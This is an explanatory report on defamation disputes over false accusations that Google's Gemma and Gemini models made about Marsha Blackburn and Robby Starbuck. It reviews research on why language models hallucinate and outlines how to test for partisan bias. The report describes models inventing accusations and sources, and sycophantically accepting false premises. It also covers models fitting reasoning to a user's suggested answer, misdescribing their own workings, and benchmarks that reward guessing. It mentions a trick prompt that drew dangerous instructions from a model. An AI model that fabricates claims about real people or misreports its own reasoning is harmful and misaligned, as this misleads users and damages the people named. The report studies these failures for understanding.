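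The models' retractions deserve more weight than their confessions about Google's motives and the number of readers, because anyone can check the retractions. There is no sign that Rolling Stone published the article, and Gemma was right to withdraw the accusation of abuse. No similar check supports the confessions, and Starbuck reports no confirmation from a Google document or employee.

### The people who read the outputs

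Apart from Gemini's figure, Starbuck gives a few accounts of other people seeing false statements. He says his children and colleagues received some, but does not say how. He also describes two encounters with people he does not name.

Starbuck says a woman asked if she could ask him an "embarrassing question", and then asked if it was true that "all those women" had accused him. She explained that her mothers' group had been discussing whether to support his business causes, and that one member had pulled up a Google AI biography of him that mentioned assault allegations. Starbuck told her the allegations were false and showed her on his phone that other companies' AI products did not repeat them. On another occasion, a stranger told him he had read on Google AI that Starbuck took part in the Capitol riot, and seemed to believe it.

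The story about the mothers' group is the more useful of the two because it describes possible harm to Starbuck from ordinary chatbot use, with nobody trying to provoke a false answer. But the woman apparently had not seen the biography on her own screen, and Starbuck does not say which Google product the group used. He dates the encounter only to "earlier this year". If it happened before August, the group read something other than the 22 outputs. At a hearing in March 2026, his lawyer acknowledged that Google would eventually have to ask for these people's names and question them, and that this was "probably our problem".

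Starbuck writes that a "third party" submitted the 15 August queries that produced the stories about his ex-wife and Anya Romanovsky. He doesn't identify this person or say whether they were working with him. For most of the other outputs, he doesn't say who typed the questions.

### Google's answer

Google has given two main explanations. On the day Starbuck sued, Castañeda attributed most of the claims to Bard's hallucinations in 2023. The Star also quotes him as saying "if you're creative enough, you can prompt a chatbot to say something misleading".

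Google's explanation about Bard doesn't fit the dates of the 22 outputs or the focus of the complaint. Starbuck spends 16 numbered paragraphs on Bard and his early attempts to reach Google, and 42 on outputs from August to October 2025. He says he found Bard's statements about Spencer on 13 December 2023, which would have left Google less than three weeks to address them that year, and he was still complaining in February 2024. Some press coverage may have made Google's answer look better than it was. For example, the ABA Journal summary names Bard and Gemini but not Gemma, the model behind most of the 22 outputs.

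Google gave its second explanation on 17 November, when it asked the court to dismiss the case. *Google asks court to dismiss conservative influencer's AI defamation lawsuit* (Brittain, 2025) reports that the company argued Starbuck had deliberately misused its tools to make them hallucinate, and that he "fails to name a single person who was actually misled". techyes quotes the filing's phrase "misuse of developer tools to induce hallucinations". Starbuck's lawyer Krista Baughman called Google's argument "equal parts rank falsehood and victim blaming".

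This explanation is harder to dismiss because Starbuck never says which page or program produced the outputs. The 14 attributed to Gemma quite likely came from a developer tool, since Google did not offer Gemma as a consumer assistant. The six attributed to Gemini could have come from either the consumer app or AI Studio. A developer tool would be an odd choice for the members of a mothers' group, though nobody has established what they used.

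Whether the charge of misuse holds depends on the prompts, and Starbuck quotes only one from 2025. On 21 August somebody asked Gemma whether he had "been accused of sexual assault", almost the same question that Blackburn quotes about herself. Gemma replied that the question required "extreme caution and sensitivity", then told the story of Brittany McPhail, including a police report, journal entries and therapy records. If that was the whole exchange, "misuse" is a poor description of it, because an honest user might well ask that question.

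Other questions, which he only paraphrases, were more leading. Gemma gave the figure of "at least 8 women" after someone asked how many victims Starbuck had. Gemini wrote that one of three anonymous accusers was a minor after someone asked about their ages. Both questions imply that there were victims. A hostile user might ask them to get a worse answer, but someone who believed the previous answer might also ask them. The full conversations would show which kind of user asked, and Starbuck or whoever typed the prompts may still have them.

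## Why would a language model invent an accusation and its sources?

At the hearing in October 2025, Blackburn asked Erickson what Google was feeding Gemma. Gemma could have produced the story about the state trooper even if its training data contained no such story, because language models write false statements even when they learn only from true ones. Nobody seems to have published a trace of how Gemma or Gemini arrived at these outputs. Research on other questions, and partly on other models, gives a good general explanation, but it doesn't establish what caused the trooper story or the accusations against Starbuck.

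### The text that usually follows the question

When a user asks whether anyone has accused a certain politician of rape, the model gives high probabilities to words that usually follow such a question. People mostly write about the subject when the answer is yes. Newspapers report accusations and encyclopaedias give them their own headings, but hardly anyone publishes a page saying that a particular senator has never faced one.

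A calculation with invented numbers shows how misleading this can be. Imagine 1,000 politicians, of whom 20 face an accusation. Writers publish 50 pages about each of those 20, and one page for every ten of the other 980, saying that there is no accusation. The share of pages that describe an accusation is then

$$\frac{20\times 50}{20\times 50+980\times 0.1}=\frac{1000}{1098}\approx 0.91$$

Only 2 per cent of the politicians face an accusation, but 91 per cent of the pages describe one. A model that reproduced these pages faithfully would answer "yes" far too often when asked whether a politician has been accused. What the model has learned about the particular politician and its later training in how to answer questions both counteract this tendency.

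Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues give a harmless example in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025). They tested Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model made by their employer, Anthropic. When they used it only to continue the text "Michael Batkin plays the sport of", it added "pickleball". The model had no information about a Michael Batkin, but a sentence like that normally ends with a sport. When they asked it the same thing in a chat, it apologised and wrote that it could not find a record of him.

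Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that any model that learns to match a large body of text will make some factual errors, whether or not it writes one token at a time. Their proof assumes that the training text contains no false statements, and they expect real models to do worse.

The proof uses an imaginary test, in which half the statements are true and half are plausible falsehoods. Anyone can use a language model to take this test, by marking a statement as true whenever the model gives it a probability above some threshold. A model that often fails the test must also write falsehoods, since it gives many of them about as much probability as the truth. For questions and answers the result is

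$$\mathrm{err}\;\ge\;2\,\mathrm{err}_{\mathrm{test}}-\frac{\max_c|V_c|}{\min_c|E_c|}-\delta$$

where err is the share of the model's answers that are false, and err with the subscript "test" is the share of the test it gets wrong. The fraction compares the number of acceptable answers to a question *c* with the number of false ones. The last term, δ, measures how far the model's probabilities depart from the frequencies in its training text. It is usually small after pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, in which the model learns from the bulk of its text.

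Suppose every question asks for a birthday that the training text never mentions. Each question has two acceptable answers, the right date and "I don't know", and 364 false ones, so the fraction is about 0.005. The model can do no better than chance on the test, so its error there is about one half. The right-hand side is then nearly 1, so almost all of the model's answers must be false.

A yes-or-no question, however, has only one false answer and at least one acceptable one, so the fraction is 1 or more and the formula guarantees nothing. The proof therefore helps to explain the trooper, the prescription drugs and the year 1987, which Gemma had to fill in once it had started to describe an accusation, but not why it started to describe one. The shortage of pages that answer "no" is a better explanation for that, although nobody has measured that shortage for this question.

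Kalai and colleagues also estimate how common factual errors should be. If 20 per cent of the birthdays in the training text occur only once, a model that has only been pretrained should get at least about 20 per cent of birthdays wrong. This reasoning builds on Alan Turing's method of using the number of things seen exactly once to estimate how many remain unseen. The correct answer about Blackburn was probably missing from the training text, because before her letter almost nobody had a reason to write that no state trooper had accused her of anything.

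### How few facts a small model holds

The test of short factual questions on which the largest Gemma 3 scored 10.0 is called SimpleQA. OpenAI's *Introducing SimpleQA* describes how it separates correct answers, incorrect answers and questions that the model did not attempt. OpenAI found that its smaller models answered fewer questions correctly, and suggested that they have less knowledge of the world. The Gemma Team report the same pattern for Gemma. These are their scores, in per cent, beside those of two models in OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), a post that accompanies the paper by Kalai and colleagues:

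| Model | Correct | Incorrect | Not attempted |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemma 3, 1 billion parameters | 2.2 | not given | not given |
| Gemma 3, 4 billion | 4.0 | not given | not given |
| Gemma 3, 12 billion | 6.3 | not given | not given |
| Gemma 3, 27 billion | 10.0 | not given | not given |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 29.9 | not given | not given |
| Gemini 2.0 Pro | 44.3 | not given | not given |
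| OpenAI o4-mini | 24 | 75 | 1 |
| OpenAI gpt-5-thinking-mini | 22 | 26 | 52 |

All of these models were available by the end of August 2025, so they are reasonable comparisons for whichever models produced the outputs, though newer models may do better. Google and OpenAI each tested their own models, so a difference of a few points between a Google row and an OpenAI row means little.

Blackburn and Starbuck did not say which Gemma model they were quoting, but every Gemma 2 and Gemma 3 model in the Gemma Team's comparison got at most one question in ten right. The three sizes of Gemma 2, the previous generation, scored 2.8%, 5.3% and 9.2%.

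Castro claims that only the one-billion-parameter Gemma 3 gave the false answer about Blackburn, but these scores don't readily explain why the next size up would have done better. It scored 4.0 against 2.2, so neither model holds many facts about anyone. The gap is much wider on the test of whether an answer sticks to a supplied document, where the smaller model scores 36.4 and the larger 70.1, and on MMLU-Pro, a test of harder multiple-choice questions, where they score 14.7 and 43.6. If Castro is right, the smallest model may have failed as much because it handled the question poorly as because it lacked facts.

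A model with few facts doesn't have to fabricate, because it can abstain. OpenAI points out that abstaining can even be easier for a small model. A model that has learned no Māori can answer a question in Māori with "I don't know", but one that has learned a little has to estimate how far to rely on it. Size alone may not explain the fabrications, because Starbuck attributes six of the 22 outputs to Gemini, and Gemini 2.0 Pro answered over four times as many questions correctly as the largest Gemma 3.

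### A familiar name with little behind it

Two research groups, one of which used Gemma, have studied the inner workings of language models to find out why the models decline to answer some questions and guess at others.

In *Do I Know This Entity?* (2024), Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues studied the 2-billion- and 9-billion-parameter versions of Gemma 2. They took basketball players, films, cities and songs from Wikidata, an open database, and asked the models for facts about each, such as where a player was born. They labelled a name "known" if the model got at least two facts right and "unknown" if it got them all wrong, and discarded the rest.

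They then examined the numbers that a model computes internally as it reads a name. They used a sparse autoencoder, which splits these numbers into thousands of components, only a few of which are active at any moment. Some components were active almost only on known names, and others almost only on unknown ones. The same components separated known from unknown names of players, films, cities and songs. In the 2-billion-parameter model, the main "known" component is active on the film *12 Angry Men*, and the main "unknown" one on the non-existent "20 Angry Men".

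To find out whether these components affect the answer, the researchers changed them. They added a multiple of a component's direction, *d*, to the model's internal numbers, *x*, at the end of the name and at the few tokens that close the user's message:

$$x_{\text{new}}=x+\alpha d$$

Researchers asked the chat version of the smaller Gemma 2 model 100 questions about unknown names, some of which it normally declined to answer. With the "unknown" component turned up, it declined almost every time. When they altered the parameters so the model could no longer use that component, it declined far less often. Turning up the "known" component also reduced refusals, but only slightly. In one case, the unmodified model declined to answer a question about a made-up player called Wilson Brown, but gave false details about him when the researchers turned up the "known" component. The larger Gemma 2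 model showed similar but weaker effects.

Lindsey and colleagues found a related mechanism in Claude 3.5 Haiku. In a chat, a group of components that lead the model to reply "I can't answer" seems to be active by default. Components for familiar names suppress this group, which lets the model answer that Michael Jordan played basketball. When the researchers turned up the "familiar" components for an unfamiliar name, Michael Batkin, the model named a seemingly random sport, sometimes chess.

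The researchers' most useful example for understanding the Blackburn story is a fabrication they did not provoke in this way. They asked the model to name one paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, and it named "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", a famous paper he did not write. When they asked the same question about Josh Batson, a less famous researcher on their own team, it declined to answer. Some of the model's components for familiar names were weakly active during the Karpathy question, and when the researchers strongly suppressed them, the model declined that question too. It had apparently treated his name as familiar without knowing a paper he had written, then named one that seemed plausible for someone like him.

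A model can also recognise a name without having correct information about it. *Entity recognition feature steering in Gemma 2 2B*, a forum post that follows up on both studies, reports that Gemma placed the Eiffel Tower in Dubai when prompted in Arabic. The recognition mechanism worked in much the same way for this error as it does for correct facts.

The same is quite likely true of senators and activists with a national following. Their names occur often enough in the training text for a model to recognise them, but a small model holds few details about their lives. A model might answer "I don't know" more often when asked about a private person with an unusual name. This is only a prediction from these experiments, because neither group asked about accusations.

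Lindsey and colleagues needed quite strong interventions to get interesting effects, which suggests they had found only part of the mechanism. They also say their method gives satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they try, and that they chose to present successes. Still, the two groups used different methods on models from different companies and reached similar conclusions.

Researchers could try the same thing on the trooper story, because Gemma's parameters are public. They would need to know which Gemma model produced it and the full prompt. Only Google could do this for Gemini.

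### Tests that reward guessing

After pretraining, developers train a model further to hold a conversation and to avoid falsehoods. Kalai and colleagues argue that fabrications survive this stage partly because most tests give one point for a correct answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". A model whose developer wants a high score should therefore guess whenever it doesn't know the answer.

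If a guess has a probability *p* of being right and a wrong answer costs *k* points, the average score for guessing is

$$p-(1-p)\,k$$

A guess with a 5 per cent chance of being right therefore scores 0.05 on average when errors cost nothing, which is better than the 0 for abstaining. With a penalty of 3 points for an error, the same guess scores 0.05 − 0.95 × 3 = −2.8, and abstaining is much better. In general, guessing pays only if *p* is greater than *k*/(1 + *k*), which is 75 per cent for a penalty of 3. Kalai and colleagues propose that tests state such a threshold in their instructions. (For 75 per cent their text prints a penalty of 2, but their own formula gives 3.)

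The ranking of the two OpenAI models in the table depends on how the test is marked. If only correct answers count, o4-mini scores slightly higher, with 24 per cent against 22 for gpt-5-thinking-mini. But o4-mini was wrong nearly three times as often. With a penalty of 3 points per wrong answer, it would score −201 per 100 questions and gpt-5-thinking-mini −56. Both models store about the same number of the facts in the test, but gpt-5-thinking-mini often abstains when o4-mini guesses.

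Kalai and colleagues checked ten popular tests and found that nine give no credit for declining to answer. The tenth, WildBench, may give partial credit, but a fair answer containing a fabrication can still score higher. The Gemma Team use versions of at least three of the nine (MMLU-Pro, GPQA and MATH) to compare Gemma 3 with earlier models.

That isn't evidence that Google trained Gemma to guess. The Gemma Team write that they added examples of hedging and refusal to later training to reduce fabrications, and that scores for factual accuracy improved without harm to other scores. They do not report how often the finished models abstain on SimpleQA, which would be more useful here.

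Another part of Gemma's training may have had the opposite effect. In the later stage, too, Gemma 3 learned to imitate a larger model that was already good at answering questions. The larger model can answer many questions from memory that the smaller one cannot, so the smaller one may learn to produce a confident answer without having the fact. Kalai and colleagues cite an experiment by Gekhman and colleagues in which training a model on information new to it first lowered the rate of fabrication and later raised it. It is unknown whether anything similar happened to Gemma.

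Another problem with using such tests to prepare a model for questions about real people is that a false accusation of rape loses no more points than a wrong date of birth. Kalai and colleagues agree that the ideal penalty might depend on the likely harm, but they consider such a penalty impractical because the harm depends on the question, the product and its users.

### Links to pages that never existed

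A news site's web addresses usually follow a pattern. They start with the site's name, often followed by a section such as politics and a date, and end with the words of the headline joined by hyphens. A model that has just written a story about a senator and a trooper can make up an address to match, and each part will look right because it resembles thousands of real ones.

Blackburn reported that some of Gemma's links led to unrelated articles. This probably happened because many sites find an article by a number in its address and ignore the words around it, so an invented number may match a real article about something else.

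Researchers have seen language models invent references and names in many subjects. *Phantom Citations or Phantom Detectors?* (2026) traces the problem in academic writing back to 2023, when Alkaissi and McFarlane reported that ChatGPT had made up references. *Investigating Security Implications of Automatically Generated Code on the Software Supply Chain* (2025) describes model-written code that refers to software packages, web domains and user accounts that do not exist. An outsider can register one of these names and put something harmful behind it. An invented Rolling Stone article doesn't carry that risk, since only the magazine can publish on its own site.

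Search helps but doesn't fully solve the problem. *Can Large Language Models Provide Security & Privacy Advice?* (2023), an early comparison, tested ChatGPT, which then had no web access, and Bard, which did, on 122 common misconceptions. ChatGPT produced 946 web addresses and Bard only 66, but a higher percentage of Bard's were valid in every category. According to Starbuck, Bard gave him dead links about Richard Spencer that same year.

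*Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch, 2026) tested ten newer systems from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, all with access to search. It counted a web address as fabricated if it did not load and the Wayback Machine, a public archive of web pages, had no copy from any date. Claude 3.5 Sonnet fabricated 3.0 per cent of its addresses, and Gemini 2.5 Pro fabricated 4.8 per cent with ordinary search. The highest rate, 13.3 per cent, came from Gemini 2.5 Pro in its "deep research" mode, which runs many searches and writes a long report. Rao and colleagues suspect that a system combining many pages may blend the patterns of their addresses into new ones, but they could not look inside the systems to check.

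For four of the OpenAI systems, every web address that failed to load was also missing from the archive. If those systems had copied the addresses from an outdated search index, the archive should have had copies of some of the dead pages.

The count has errors in both directions. It treats a real page as fabricated if the page disappeared before the archive saved it, and it misses links that open an unrelated article, like some of Blackburn's, because Rao and colleagues checked only whether an address loads. The systems they tested also had real search results to copy from. Nothing suggests that Gemma had any when it produced the trooper story, so its rate of fabricated links was probably much higher.

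### How one invention leads to the next

A model's earlier answers are part of its input, so once it has invented an accuser, a request for details can lead it to invent more about her. This would account for the supposed Rolling Stone story. Starbuck alleges that when Gemma was asked about the article, its account escalated from unwanted advances to a punch and a thrown lamp. Gemma had no source for these details, so it extended the story it had already told. Kalai and colleagues mention this kind of "snowballing" among the causes that other researchers have proposed.

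The same thing can happen within a single answer. Lindsey and colleagues studied a trick prompt that got Claude 3.5 Haiku to start giving dangerous instructions it would normally refuse to give. The model stopped only when it began a new sentence, which it opened with "However". Until then, the pull of grammar and consistency with what it had already written kept it going. When the researchers told it not to use punctuation, it continued for longer. A model that has started to describe an accusation may find it hard to stop for the same reason, although the study looked at dangerous instructions rather than false claims.

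The user's wording also matters. Sycophancy is a model's tendency to go along with what the user seems to believe or want. Some sycophancy is unsurprising, because developers train models partly on human feedback and people tend to like agreement. A question with a false premise, such as how many victims Starbuck has, invites sycophancy, and people usually answer "how many?" with a number.

In one example, Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for the cosine of 23423, which it could not calculate directly, and gave it an answer suggested by the user. The model wrote steps that looked like a solution but had fitted them to the suggested answer. This is only one arithmetic example, in a model that has no part in the dispute with Google, but it shows that a model can write out apparent reasoning to support what the user has proposed.

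In their study of names, the components that lead to "I can't answer" are also active when the model corrects the premise of a question. If a familiar name suppresses these components, the model may become less likely to correct a false premise about that person, just as it becomes less likely to decline to answer, though they did not test this directly.

Asking a model whether it knows the facts is a weak check. Ferrando and colleagues asked Gemma 2 whether it was sure it knew a given player, film, city or song, and told it to answer yes or no. The smaller version tended towards "yes" even for names where it had got every fact wrong.

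Pressure can also lead a model to retract a claim. When a user tells a model that it has made something up, an apology is the most natural continuation, and Gemma's "I fabricated that information" fits this pattern. Gemma's retraction happened to be correct, but a user who insisted that a true statement was false might get a similar apology, so a retraction under pressure isn't reliable evidence about the original claim.

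### Why a model's "admission" proves little

Starbuck relies on outputs in which Gemini described its false statements as deliberate and gave the number of people who had received them. These outputs may be invented too, since a model ordinarily has no access to Google's motives or records.

Models are unreliable even when describing what they have just done. Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for the sum of 36 and 59, and it answered 95. Inside the model, one set of components had estimated that the sum was near 92, while another had calculated from the 6 and the 9 that it must end in 5. When asked how it had reached the answer, the model described the school method of adding the ones, carrying the 1 and adding the tens. According to Lindsey and colleagues, the model had learned to explain addition by imitating explanations in its training text, separately from learning to add.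 In another test, it said it had used a calculator, which it did not have.

A language model has little way of knowing Google's motives. If executives had ordered a bias against conservatives, their instructions would be in emails and meeting notes, which are unlikely to be in the training text. Researchers could look for the effects of such an order by measuring the model's answers about many different people, but the model's own description of the order would add no evidence. The web also contains plenty of articles that accuse technology companies of silencing critics, and a model could easily repeat those accusations in a conversation about false claims against a conservative activist.

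The model apparently had no way to know how many people had read its claims. Google fixes a model's parameters before the public uses it, so any count of later conversations would be in the company's logs. A program could have pasted such a count into the prompt, but Starbuck offers no sign that one did. Without it, the model would have made up a figure like 2,843,917 just as it made up the year 1987 in the trooper story, because a statistic fit at that point in the text.

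Models make some correct statements about themselves because their developers put the information in the training examples, which is why Gemma gives its name as Gemma. The Gemma Team filtered out examples of "mistaken self-identification", presumably because a model trained on them might give another model's name. Gemma's statements about its own design could also be correct if they repeated Google's documentation, but then the documentation would be the evidence.

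A model does have some inside information about whether its answer is likely to be wrong. Ferrando and colleagues found a component in an early 2-billion-parameter Gemma that tended to be more active, before the model had written anything, on questions it would answer incorrectly. Given one question the model would get right and one it would get wrong, the component's activity identified the one it would get wrong about 73 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent by chance. A signal like this might sometimes help a model withdraw a false claim about Starbuck. But the signal concerns facts about films, songs and cities, and contains no information about why Google built the model or how many people have used it.

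## Were conservatives singled out?

Blackburn and Starbuck both accuse Google of more than carelessness. In her October letter, Blackburn described a "consistent pattern of bias against conservative figures" in Google's AI. She wrote that the bias might be intentional or might come from "ideologically biased training data". On 3 November she went further, saying in her office's *Google Pulls Gemma from AI Studio* (2025) that Google "has a long history of targeting, censoring, and smearing conservatives".

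Other Republicans had already made similar accusations. In June 2024, Senators Cynthia Lummis, Mike Lee and JD Vance wrote to Pichai about Gemini. They objected to outputs that "intentionally disregard" historical facts to fit "woke ideology", according to *Lummis, Lee and Vance Demand Answers from Google Over Woke Gemini AI* (2024), published by Lummis's office.

Starbuck makes the most serious version of the charge, alleging that Google deliberately engineered Gemini to damage people whose politics its executives dislike. His main evidence is an "admission" that Gemini generated, which is unreliable.

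His complaint contains better evidence that politics affected the outputs, though he doesn't emphasize it. Gemma and Gemini allegedly placed him at the Capitol riot, and Gemma also linked him to Georgia's investigation of the 2020 election. A model would be unlikely to invent either story about a Democrat. The invented sources fit the same pattern. The models cited non-existent articles from the Daily Beast on five different days, and others from Salon, Raw Story and Media Matters, all of which often criticize conservatives. They also cited the New York Post and the Tennessee Star, which lean conservative, but much of the material resembles what a conservative activist's opponents would write about him.

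This suggests that a person's politics can influence what kind of falsehood a model invents. It doesn't show that the model invents falsehoods about conservatives more often. For example, if asked about a progressive activist, the same model might invent an arrest at a violent protest and cite Fox News.

### The Ocasio-Cortez comparison

The complaint directly compares a conservative with a Democrat only once. Starbuck alleges that Bard wrote arguments for executing him, citing the "[s]everity of his hateful rhetoric" and the "closure and peace" his death would bring to the families of his supposed victims. When someone asked Bard to argue that "AOC [Democratic congresswoman Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez] should be put to death for offending people", it refused and explained why. Starbuck concludes that Bard had "political animus baked into its algorithm".

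Starbuck quotes only the prompt about Ocasio-Cortez, so nobody can check whether Bard received the same request about him. If it did, and consistently responded this way, that would be a disturbing double standard. But Starbuck also writes that Bard based its arguments on the false version of him it had already generated, in which he admired a white supremacist. If that material was still in the conversation, Bard was continuing a very different text from the one about Ocasio-Cortez.

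Ocasio-Cortez is also a nationally known member of Congress, and Starbuck has never served there. Google may have been stricter about requests about killing elected officials. A similarly famous Republican member of Congress would be a fairer comparison. Starbuck also reports only one answer about each person, and models can accept a request once and refuse it the next time.

Even proof that Bard applied a double standard when refusing violent requests in 2023 would not establish whether Gemma invented more accusations about Republicans in 2025.

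### Intent, training data or no difference

Blackburn's two possible causes are separate claims, and it is also possible that party makes no difference to how often the models fabricate.

If Google did this on purpose, somebody there must have written instructions, chosen training examples or rewarded damaging answers about certain people. Starbuck's lawyers may now be able to ask for the documents this would have left and for testimony from employees who know about it, but no such evidence has become public. On Starbuck's account, prominent critics of Google should also fare worse than conservatives who have never bothered the company.

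The outputs look more like ordinary fabrication than a planned smear, though Google could have carried out such a plan badly. The name of Starbuck's supposed ex-wife changed within days, and Gemma's output retracted one accusation but included another. Blackburn herself reported that Gemini, which has far more consumer users than Gemma, produced no accusations against her.

Skewed training data could bias a model against conservatives without anyone intending it. If the web contains more articles about misconduct by conservatives than by progressives, a model may become more likely to generate an accusation after a conservative's name. Other companies train on much of the same web, so their models should show a similar gap. Starbuck says other chatbots rejected Google's accusations about him when asked. That counts somewhat against this explanation, although those chatbots may have searched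 the web first. On the other hand, he had already sued Meta over false claims from its AI.

Researchers can investigate where any difference arose in Gemma because Google publishes both its pre-trained and instruction-tuned versions. If the pre-trained version already fabricates more about conservatives, the likely source is its training text or the larger model it learned to imitate. If only the instruction-tuned version does, the likely source is Google's later training. Even then, the difference could be accidental, so proving intent would still require documents or witnesses.

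Blackburn's first letter names two victims, herself and Starbuck, and no Democrat for comparison. Two examples can't establish that conservatives are "disproportionately targeted", which is a claim about rates. If party makes no difference, the models should fabricate claims roughly as often about Republicans as about otherwise similar Democrats. Blackburn and Starbuck would then be the known victims mainly because they looked for false claims and complained.

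### One informal test with Democrats

Axios reported that Bhatia, in his reply to Blackburn, invited her to try a "name associated with different political views". The suggestion was sensible, but Google could easily have run the test itself, and the published parts of his letter include no results. In her second letter, Blackburn repeated the charge of bias without taking up the suggestion.

Castro wrote, based on his own testing or someone else's, that the one-billion-parameter Gemma 3 gave "nearly identical responses" to the same question about several Democratic senators. He concluded that there was no evidence of partisan targeting. If he is right about the responses, Gemma doesn't invent such accusations only about conservatives. There might also be little room for a partisan gap in that model, because if it answers "yes" about nearly every senator, it can't do so much more often for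 Republicans.

But Castro does not name the Democrats or say how many there were, so his result is hard to evaluate. The "nearly identical" results could also differ in how serious the accusations were. And he doesn't report asking Gemini about any Democrats, although Starbuck is suing over its outputs too.

Castro's employer, the Center for Data Innovation, also has a connection to Google. It is part of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), as ITIF's *Center for Data Innovation* confirms. ITIF's *Our Supporters* lists Google's parent company, Alphabet, among donors of more than $10,000 in the past fiscal year. Many other technology companies are on the list, and a donation doesn't make a test wrong, but the funding is another reason to want the transcripts.

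Nobody seems to have published a larger test that counts false accusations by party, for Gemma or for similar models. Researchers have audited chatbots on other subjects, such as how accurately they answer questions about emerging news. Stanford HAI's *Reading Today's Headlines Through AI* (2026) describes one such study of six commercial chatbots, which found substantial differences between regions and "acute fragility under imperfect prompts". That study concerns accuracy about the news, which is different from inventing crimes.

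### How to test for partisan bias

A fair test would start with pairs of politicians, one from each party, matched by office, sex, length of service and amount of press coverage. Coverage matters because a model is more likely to decline to answer questions about little-known people. The test would exclude anyone who has actually been accused of sexual misconduct, because "yes" would be the correct answer to a question about whether they had been accused.

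Testers would ask exactly the same questions about everyone, starting a new conversation each time. The questions should include Blackburn's question about rape accusations and an open question such as "Who is Marsha Blackburn?", which would also catch false claims like those about the Capitol riot. Testers would have to keep the model version and settings fixed, and repeat each question many times because the answers vary.

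People would then judge which answers contain a false accusation and how serious it is. They should not know whom an answer is about, so somebody must first remove the name, party, state and any other identifying detail. The researchers should publish the questions and the judging rules before they begin. Otherwise they could try several versions and report only the one they like.

How many answers they need depends on how large a difference they want to detect. For fabrication rates *p*₁ and *p*₂ in the two parties, the approximate number of answers per party is

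$$n\approx\frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,[\,p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)\,]}{(p_1-p_2)^2}$$

The 1.96 limits the risk of a false alarm to 5 per cent, and the 0.84 gives the test an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real difference. For rates of 10 and 15 per cent, the formula gives about 680 answers per party, and a slightly more exact version gives about 690. A large bias would take far fewer answers to detect, about 60 per party if the rates were 10 and 30 per cent.

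These figures assume that the answers are independent, but 20 answers about the same senator aren't. If Gemma has picked up some odd association with her name, it may affect all 20. Statisticians allow for this by multiplying *n* by

$$1+(m-1)\rho$$

where *m* is the number of answers per politician and ρ measures how much more alike answers about one politician are than answers about different ones. Suppose ρ is 0.1, which is only a guess because nobody has measured it here. With 20 answers per politician, the multiplier is 2.9, so the test needs about 2,000 answers about 100 politicians from each party. Asking more often about the same people soon stops helping. However many times the researchers repeated the question, they would still need about 70 politicians per party. The Senate has only 100 members in all, so they would have to include members of the House or state governors.

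Researchers could also ask about invented politicians and change only the party. For example, they could ask about a fictional Republican senator from Ohio, then repeat the question with "Democratic" in place of "Republican". This would isolate the effect of the party label better than comparing real people, who always differ in other ways. But a model might respond differently to questions about invented people than to questions about famous ones, so the test with real names would still be needed.

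Testing Gemma this way would not be expensive, because its smaller versions run on a laptop. Castro attributes the false answer about Blackburn to the one-billion-parameter version of Gemma 3, but nobody has identified which version produced the outputs about Starbuck, so the researchers should test several. Testing Gemini would be harder, because only Google can guarantee access to the exact models and software it used from August to October 2025.

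### Google's "least biased" model

On the day Starbuck sued, Castañeda offered a different defence to the charge of bias, saying "an independent study shows we have the least biased LLM". PPC Land (2025) noted that Google did not identify the study. It was very probably Model Slant, by the political scientists Sean Westwood of Dartmouth College and Justin Grimmer and Andrew Hall of Stanford. In May 2025, Polarization Research Lab's *Model Slant dashboard shows how American partisans view LLMs* (2025) reported that Americans perceived Google's Gemini models as the most neutral. Entrepreneur's *These Are the Most (and Least) Biased AI Models* described Gemini 2.5 as the "least biased" model in the study, which is almost Google's wording.

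The researchers put 30 political questions to 24 models from eight companies, according to Stanford Graduate School of Business. They then showed the answers to 10,007 Americans without naming the models, and collected 180,126 judgements of which answers were slanted and in which direction. Fox Business' *AI bias leans left in most instances, study finds* gives an average slant of −0.02 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and −0.17 for OpenAI's o3, where a negative number means a slant towards the Democrats. People saw no slant in Gemini 2.5 Pro's answers on 21 topics, a Democratic slant on six and a Republican slant on three. They saw a Democratic slant in o3's answers on 27 topics.

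The researchers repeated the study in late summer 2025. In Free Systems' *AI's Political Architecture*, Hall reports that people again judged every major model except Gemini to be noticeably left-leaning. If this is the study Castañeda meant, he summarised it fairly. Hall discloses paid advisory work for Meta and a16z crypto, and mentions none for Google.

Measures of slant don't always agree. Hall's respondents judged Grok, from Elon Musk's company xAI, to be the furthest left. But Axios' *Anthropic tries to measure bot bias* (2025) reports that Grok 4 scored 96 per cent for even-handedness, just behind Gemini 2.5 Pro at 97 and ahead of Anthropic's own Claude models at 95, OpenAI's GPT-5 at 89 and Meta's Llama 4 at 66. Anthropic's automated method scores, among other things, how well a model engages with opposing views and how often it refuses to answer, so a model can do well and still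 strike readers as leaning left.

Hall objects that Anthropic and OpenAI use their own models as judges, which he compares to students grading their own exams. His objection also applies to the finding, reported in Axios' *OpenAI says GPT-5 is its least biased model yet* (2025), that GPT-5 is 30 per cent less biased than earlier OpenAI models.

A chatbot that avoids a political quiz may also look neutral whatever its training has taught it. Brookings' *Is the politicization of generative AI inevitable* reports on quizzes given to seven chatbots, all of which had guardrails that were easy to get around except Gemini and Claude Sonnet 4. Rozado (2025) points out in *Measuring Political Preferences in AI Systems* that such tests also restrict answers in ways that differ from ordinary use, so he added other methods, including comparing AI-generated text with the language of Republicans and Democrats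 in Congress.

The user's apparent politics can affect the answers even more than the choice of model does. Törnberg and Schimmel (2026), in *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor*, gave three political questionnaires to six leading models and changed only how the person asking described themselves. With no description, all six leaned left. When the person claimed to be a conservative Republican, the share of answers closer to the Democrats' position fell by 28 to 62 percentage points, and all six models moved right of centre.

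Törnberg and Schimmel also asked the models to guess who was asking when the prompt didn't identify the user. The models answered that it was an auditor, a researcher or an academic. When asked what answer such a person expected, they chose the Democratic option 75 per cent of the time. These questionnaires may therefore partly measure the model's guess about its user. A user who seems to dislike Starbuck might get worse stories about him, so a test of false accusations should keep clues about the user out of the prompt or vary them deliberately.

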